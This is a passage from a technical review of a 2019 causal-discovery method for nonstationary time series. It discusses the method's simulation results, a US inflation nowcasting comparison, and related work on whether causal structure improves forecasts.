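Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with five variables and 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 time points. In one set of simulations only the causal coefficients drifted, and in the other the noise variances drifted too. They ran 50 simulations for each combination of length and type of drift. Each possible arrow had a probability of 0.3, so the graphs were sparse, typically with about three arrows and nearly three root variables.

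Huang and colleagues compared the method with LiNGAM, CD-NOD, the minimal change method and the identical boundaries method. The last two work by finding differences between separate environments, so the team cut each series into blocks of 100 time points and treated each block as an environment.

The state-space method had the highest F1 score in all eight combinations, and CD-NOD came second. The state-space method's accuracy improved slightly with longer series. Its lead when noise variances also drifted is the main empirical support for identifiability in that case. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a method can recover most arrows in a sample of graphs even if the direction cannot be determined for some parameter values.

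The simulated data also suited the method unusually well, because they came from the same family of models that it fits. Every coefficient followed an independent autoregression, and the simulations included no abrupt breaks, hidden common causes or coefficients that change together. The coefficients could drift very widely. The parameter ranges imply that their long-run standard deviations were between 0.17 and 5, compared with 0.32 to 0.71 for the noise when its variance was fixed.

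The competing methods were tested on data that violated their assumptions. At the lowest persistence, 0.8, only 11% of a deviation in a coefficient remains after ten steps. This is hardly the smooth change that CD-NOD assumes, and a block of 100 points would average over many such swings. LiNGAM normally uses non-Gaussian noise to infer direction, so it could not have done this even without drift if the noise was Gaussian, as in the paper's main model. The results show that the fitting procedure works when the model is right, but not how the methods would rank on data from another source.

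A larger benchmark, *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), does little to settle this because it includes neither the 2019 method nor CD-NOD. It tests eleven causal discovery methods for time series on data that violate common assumptions, including simulations with time-varying coefficients, but none of the eleven explicitly supports nonstationary data.

The table shows some of their results for ten variables and 1,000 time points, averaged over five runs. Each method is scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the method ranks true links above false ones. A perfect score is 100, and guessing would score about 11.

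| Method | Type | Fixed coefficients | Weaker drift | Stronger drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | Linear Granger causality | 96.3 | 47.5 | 29.7 |
| LGC | Linear Granger causality with a lasso penalty | 100.0 | 58.3 | 31.8 |
| DYNOTEARS | Linear graph fitted by optimisation | 100.0 | 46.2 | 33.8 |
| cMLP | Neural network | 99.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| CUTS | Neural network | 80.8 | 84.2 | 49.3 |
| CUTS+ | Neural network | 100.0 | 70.7 | 50.2 |

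Drift badly damaged most methods that had done well with fixed coefficients, although CUTS held up under the weaker drift. These scores are optimistic, since Yi and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on each data set, which requires knowing the true graph. The results confirm that drift is a serious problem for methods that ignore it, but they don't show whether modelling the drift solves it. The underlying linear model also had only lagged effects, so time order already gave the direction of every arrow. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the harder task that Theorem 1 addresses, finding the direction of effects within a single time step.

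## Does knowing the causal structure improve forecasts?

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why knowing the causal structure should help to forecast nonstationary data:

- Often only a few causal modules change, so the forecaster needs to update only those.
- Causal modules change independently, and usually in simpler ways than other conditional distributions, so their changes are easier to predict.
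- The forecasts are easier to interpret, because the forecaster knows which factors affect the target and how someone might influence it.

To see why causal modules might change more simply, suppose P causes Y with a coefficient of 0.5, Y causes C with a coefficient of c, and every noise variance is 1. The best prediction of Y from P and C is

(0.5P + cC) / (1 + c²)

When c rises from 1 to 2, the weight on P falls from 0.25 to 0.1 and the weight on C falls from 0.5 to 0.4. P's effect on Y hasn't changed, but C now predicts Y more precisely, so P matters less to the prediction. A forecaster who knows the graph only has to track c instead of two changing regression weights.

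This advantage depends on observing effects of the target, Y. If c stays at 1 and P's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1, only the weight on P changes. If no effects of Y were observed, the regression weights would be the causal coefficients.

The argument that few modules change applies less well to the paper's own method, because it doesn't identify stable modules and hold them fixed.

Interpretability is a separate benefit from accuracy, and it requires the correct causal graph. In the example, C predicts Y well, but changing C would not affect Y.

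### From causal graph to prediction

To predict a variable Y at time T+1, Huang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Keep only Y's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given these, no other variable helps to predict Y.
2. Take the latest estimates of the relevant coefficients and noise variances, and move each one step ahead with its autoregressive equation.
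3. Combine the modules with Bayes' rule. Y's own module gives a distribution for Y based on its causes. The module of each effect shows how probable that effect's observed value would be for each possible value of Y.
4. Draw values of Y from the combined distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It repeatedly proposes a random move from the current value, always accepts a move to a more probable value, and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. The prediction is the average of the draws, leaving out roughly the first hundred.

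Suppose P is 2, C is 3 and c is 1. Y's own module gives an estimate of 1 and C's module gives 3. The two are equally precise, so the prediction is 2. If c were 2, C's module would give 1.5 with four times the precision, and the prediction would be 1.4. The simple formula is enough here because the coefficients are known. In practice they are uncertain, and averaging over their possible values gives a distribution with no convenient formula, which is why sampling is used.

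### Predicting from the same quarter's data

The procedure needs the values of Y's effects at time T+1, and Huang and colleagues assume that the T+1 values of every variable except Y are already known. To predict inflation in the third quarter of 2010, for example, they use GDP, growth and unemployment from that same quarter. Economists call this nowcasting. It is easier than forecasting from the past alone, and for inflation it is a little artificial, because US consumer price figures for a quarter normally come out before the first GDP estimate.

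In the version of the model without lagged effects, past values affect only the variances and the relations between variables. The best forecast from the past alone is therefore always zero for every variable, and knowing the graph would not make it more accurate.

### Results on simulated data

Huang and colleagues extended each of their simulated series by ten time steps and predicted every variable at each step. They compared their method with five others that don't use a causal graph:

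- Lasso, a linear regression that drops weak predictors
- Lasso fitted to windows of 100 time points
- a Kalman filter
- a state-space model fitted with the same kind of particle filter as their own
- Gaussian process regression, which can fit nonlinear relations

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by root-mean-squared error (RMSE), for which lower is better, and compared the methods with paired Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Their method did significantly better than all five other methods in every case. The highest p-value was 0.018, against the Kalman filter. Ordinary Lasso and Gaussian process regression, which assume fixed relations, did worst.

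As in the tests of graph recovery, the simulated data suited the method. Some of the gain may also have come from ignoring irrelevant predictors, since the graphs were sparse. The experiments didn't include a regression with time-varying coefficients that used the right variables but not the causal directions, so we can't tell how much the directions contributed.

### The US economy

For the US data from 1965 to 2017, Huang and colleagues found five instantaneous arrows:

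- economic growth → inflation
- economic growth → GDP
- inflation → GDP
- inflation → unemployment
- GDP → unemployment

Huang and colleagues consider these relationships consistent with economic knowledge. For instance, inflation may reduce production by raising costs, or increase unemployment by making exports less competitive. They then predicted inflation from 2007 to 2017, adding the previous quarter's values as predictors.

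| Method | RMSE for inflation |
|---|---|
| Causal state-space method | 0.32 |
| Window-based Lasso | 0.37 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.37 |
| Lasso | 0.38 |
| Kalman filter | 0.42 |
| State-space model without a causal graph | 0.43 |

Errors are in standard deviations of inflation. The causal method's error is about 14% lower than that of the best rivals, but this result comes from a single series, and Huang and colleagues report no significance test. If the period contains 44 quarters, the total squared errors differ by only about 1.5. One quarter in which a rival missed by 1.6 and the causal method by 1.0 would account for that difference, and the period includes the financial crisis, when inflation swung sharply.

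Among the competing methods, those that assumed fixed relations did worst in the simulations, but on the US data they beat both the Kalman filter and the non-causal state-space model. Letting relations drift did not help by itself, so either the drift was too mild to matter or these two methods tracked it badly.

The method also did not gain by discarding irrelevant same-quarter variables. Growth is a direct cause of inflation, and GDP and unemployment are direct effects, so inflation's Markov blanket contains all three. The method may have benefited from dropping some lagged variables or from modelling each module separately.

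Another problem is that some of the variables are linked by definition. Growth is the percentage change in GDP, so the arrow from growth to GDP mostly describes a calculation. Cerutti (2025), in *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators*, studied the same four indicators from 1970 to 2021, with GDP in current dollars and growth adjusted for inflation. With those definitions, this quarter's GDP is roughly last quarter's GDP multiplied by one plus growth and by one plus inflation. If the 2019 paper's data followed the same definitions, a method could calculate much of inflation from growth and the two quarters' GDP. It would also be odd to read the arrow from inflation to GDP as inflation reducing production, because higher prices automatically raise GDP in current dollars.

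Cerutti's causal graph only partly supports the 2019 graph. It has a strong link from growth to GDP, but inflation is only loosely connected to the other variables. Cerutti suggests this may reflect factors outside the data, such as commodity prices or monetary policy. Cerutti's method allows for hidden common causes but not for drift, so it could miss an effect that changes sign. The disagreement therefore doesn't show which graph is wrong, but it weakens the case for using the 2019 graph to explain inflation.

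The table also lacks a forecast of no change, which can be hard to beat. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026), which forecasts US inflation using 200 candidate predictors, reports that no method beat this benchmark for quarterly changes in inflation two quarters ahead, and only one beat it four quarters ahead. Several did much better at predicting average inflation. One of them used about one predictor on average and was almost as accurate as another that used four to five, so forecasters can find short lists of predictors without a causal graph.

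### Does the order of the variables matter?

Economists often forecast with time-varying vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on the past values of all the variables. To describe relations within a quarter, many of these models put the variables in an order and let each one depend on those earlier in the order. The US graph almost fits this pattern, with the order growth, inflation, GDP, unemployment. It lacks only the arrow from growth to unemployment.

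Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2021), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Ordering in Multivariate Stochastic Volatility Models*, tested how the order of the variables affects forecasts from a widely used model. The order affected the width of the prediction intervals but not the point predictions, which are all that RMSE measures. Their result doesn't contradict the 2019 table, because Huang and colleagues had the other variables' values for the same quarter, but it suggests that the advantage might not carry over to forecasts made from past data alone.

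Arias and colleagues also found that the best order for forecasting one variable was not necessarily the best for another. The best order for a variable, judged by the probability the forecasts had assigned to the outcomes, tended to put that variable first. A true causal order would be the same whichever variable we wanted to predict, so the order that gives the best forecasts need not be causal.

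Other work suggests that the order matters more. Wu and Koop (2023), in *Estimating the ordering of variables in a VAR*, forecast better when they inferred the order from the data than when they fixed it in advance. *Large order-invariant Bayesian VARs with stochastic volatility* reports that the choice of order can noticeably affect results, probably more so in large models. *Dynamic Ordering Learning in Multivariate Forecasting* (2021) argues that a fixed order can seriously harm forecasts when the dependencies between variables change. That paper lets the order change over time, whereas Huang and colleagues keep the direction of each instantaneous arrow fixed. However, it uses the order as a forecasting tool and does not claim that the order is causal.

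### Should forecasters use only causes?

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) trained models in one setting and tested them in another, using 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models using all available variables were more accurate than models using only causes of the target, both in the original setting and in the new one. The models using only causes also lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting, although a common argument for causal prediction is that a cause's effect on the target should stay stable when other conditions change. Causal discovery algorithms did not help, since they either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better.

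The 2019 method uses effects as well as causes and updates their coefficients, so this result counts less against it than it may seem to. The earlier example shows why both features matter. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting Y, assuming P has variance 1 and the forecaster learned the original weights while c was 1.

| Current value of c | Using only P | P and C, original weights | P and C, updated weights |
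|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.50 |

When c rises to 2, including C still gives much better forecasts than using the cause alone, even with outdated weights. Including C with outdated weights does serious harm only when the effect changes sign, and a forecaster who knows the new value of c avoids that harm. The 2019 method has to estimate c from past data, so it would do well after a gradual change but could make large errors just after a sudden change of sign.

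*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) criticises Nastl and Hardt's test because some of their causal variables had unstable relations with the target, while some non-causal variables were stable and useful. If this criticism is right, the results show that causal effects are often unstable, contrary to what the usual argument assumes. That would be a reason to let causal coefficients vary over time, as Huang and colleagues do.

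Similar results appear in medicine. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a test of models trained on patients aged 75 or under and applied to older patients. A version that included non-causal variables did better than the version restricted to causal ones, despite a theorem that the restricted version is best in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the direct effects on the outcome stay the same, and its worst case is the most harmful change elsewhere. An ordinary change in the patient population may be much milder.

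### Recent comparisons in time series

Zhang, Mirallès and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting*, predicted electricity demand a day ahead in nine cities and regions of Ontario. They compared weather variables selected by a causal discovery method with those selected by a filter based on statistical association, testing both selections in three neural networks. The causal method kept surface temperature, for example, but dropped radiation, which affects demand mainly through temperature.

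Measured by mean absolute error, causal selection gave the best result in seven places with one network and five with another, including ties. For the third network, the researchers report that causal selection and the non-causal filter each did best in four places, but their published errors show the filter doing best in four and causal selection in three. Most gains were small. In Toronto, the best network's average error was 24.4 megawatt-hours with causal selection, 24.5 with the filter and 25.4 with all the weather variables.

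The study also tested forecasts for Toronto and Ottawa during extreme weather, when causal selection should be most useful if causal relations are more stable. In both cities, the most accurate combination used causal selection, and its average error was 4% to 5% lower than that of the next best. But in Ottawa, one of the other networks did worse with causal selection than with any other set of variables. Its error was 38.9 megawatt-hours, compared with 27.2 when it used all the variables.

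*Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting* (2025) reports that causal selection of predictors had the highest median accuracy for hurricane forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. The alternatives included selection by correlation, selection by importance in a random forest, and no selection. Causal selection did not have this advantage at 96 and 120 hours.

Choosing a few relevant variables helps most when there are many candidates. *Causal Local States* (Braun, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system of 90 variables in independent groups of three. A single model trained on all 90, which memory limits restricted to linear features, could not predict the system. Separate models, each using only a few selected variables, stayed accurate for about 1,000 steps. Braun and colleagues selected variables mainly by how much they improved prediction. In two other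 simulated systems, the resulting forecasts were about as good as those of a model given the true network. Selection has much less room to improve forecasts when there are only four US economic variables.

A causal graph can also make forecasts worse if it is wrong and the forecaster cannot correct it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond All-to-All*, started a neural forecaster from a graph found by causal discovery and then let training revise the links. On one electricity dataset, the graph helped most when training could revise it. The mean squared error was 0.406, compared with 0.418 when they kept the graph fixed and 0.425 when they started without one. In a test on weather data, deleting 30% of the graph's links raised the fixed version's error by up to about 18% but affected the adjustable version much less. Huang and colleagues update the strengths of the links over time,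 but a link that their threshold has deleted is no longer used in the forecast.

The case for causal knowledge is stronger when someone intervenes in a system. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example where two variables had a correlation of −0.49, but changing the first had almost no effect on the second. A causal model predicted the second variable with an error of 0.005, while a vector autoregression relied on the correlation and had an error of 0.936. But across 157 cases where the intervention had no causal path to the target, the causal model was more accurate only 45% of the time. Its largest gains came where misleading correlations were strong.

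### From drifting coefficients to hidden states

*When and How* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which Kun Zhang also co-authored, introduced IDEA, another method for nonstationary forecasting. IDEA assumes that hidden variables generate the data, whereas the 2019 model uses hidden coefficients to link observed variables. Some of IDEA's hidden variables follow fixed rules based on their own past, while others depend on the current "environment", which is also hidden and can switch at any time. If the data are a car's speed, for example, the environment might be whether the driver is accelerating or braking. Engine power would change with the environment, while road conditions would not.

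To make a forecast, IDEA estimates which environments occurred in the recent past, uses the estimated switching probabilities to predict the next ones, and projects the hidden variables forward. Unlike the 2019 procedure, it doesn't need any values from the time being forecast.

Li and colleagues tested IDEA on eight real benchmark datasets, including electricity use, traffic, exchange rates and flu cases. They report that it beat its strongest rivals on most tasks, by 1.7% to 12%. For flu cases 12 steps ahead, its mean squared error was 1.218, compared with 1.491 for the next best method, but for exchange rates 72 steps ahead, one rival was slightly better. The rivals were mostly neural networks with quite different designs, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the causal assumptions.

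IDEA also has demanding conditions. Its theory assumes that the user knows the number of environments, and separating n environment-dependent hidden variables requires at least 2n + 1 environments. IDEA does not produce a graph of how the observed variables affect each other, so an economist could not use it to learn whether inflation affects unemployment.

Wang, Wang and Biwei Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, used forecasting to find causal structure, rather than using causal structure to improve forecasts. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only to predict the next values of a time series. They then measured how much each prediction depended on each past value and treated the strongest dependences as causal arrows. In simulations that included nonstationary data, the resulting graphs were about as accurate as,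 or more accurate than, those from standard causal discovery methods. Their theory assumes no instantaneous effects, so it doesn't cover the arrows that Huang and colleagues looked for in 2019.

If a forecaster can learn the lagged causal structure on its own, giving it the graph should help less as the data grows. The US series has only about 200 quarters, so a correct graph could still help there.
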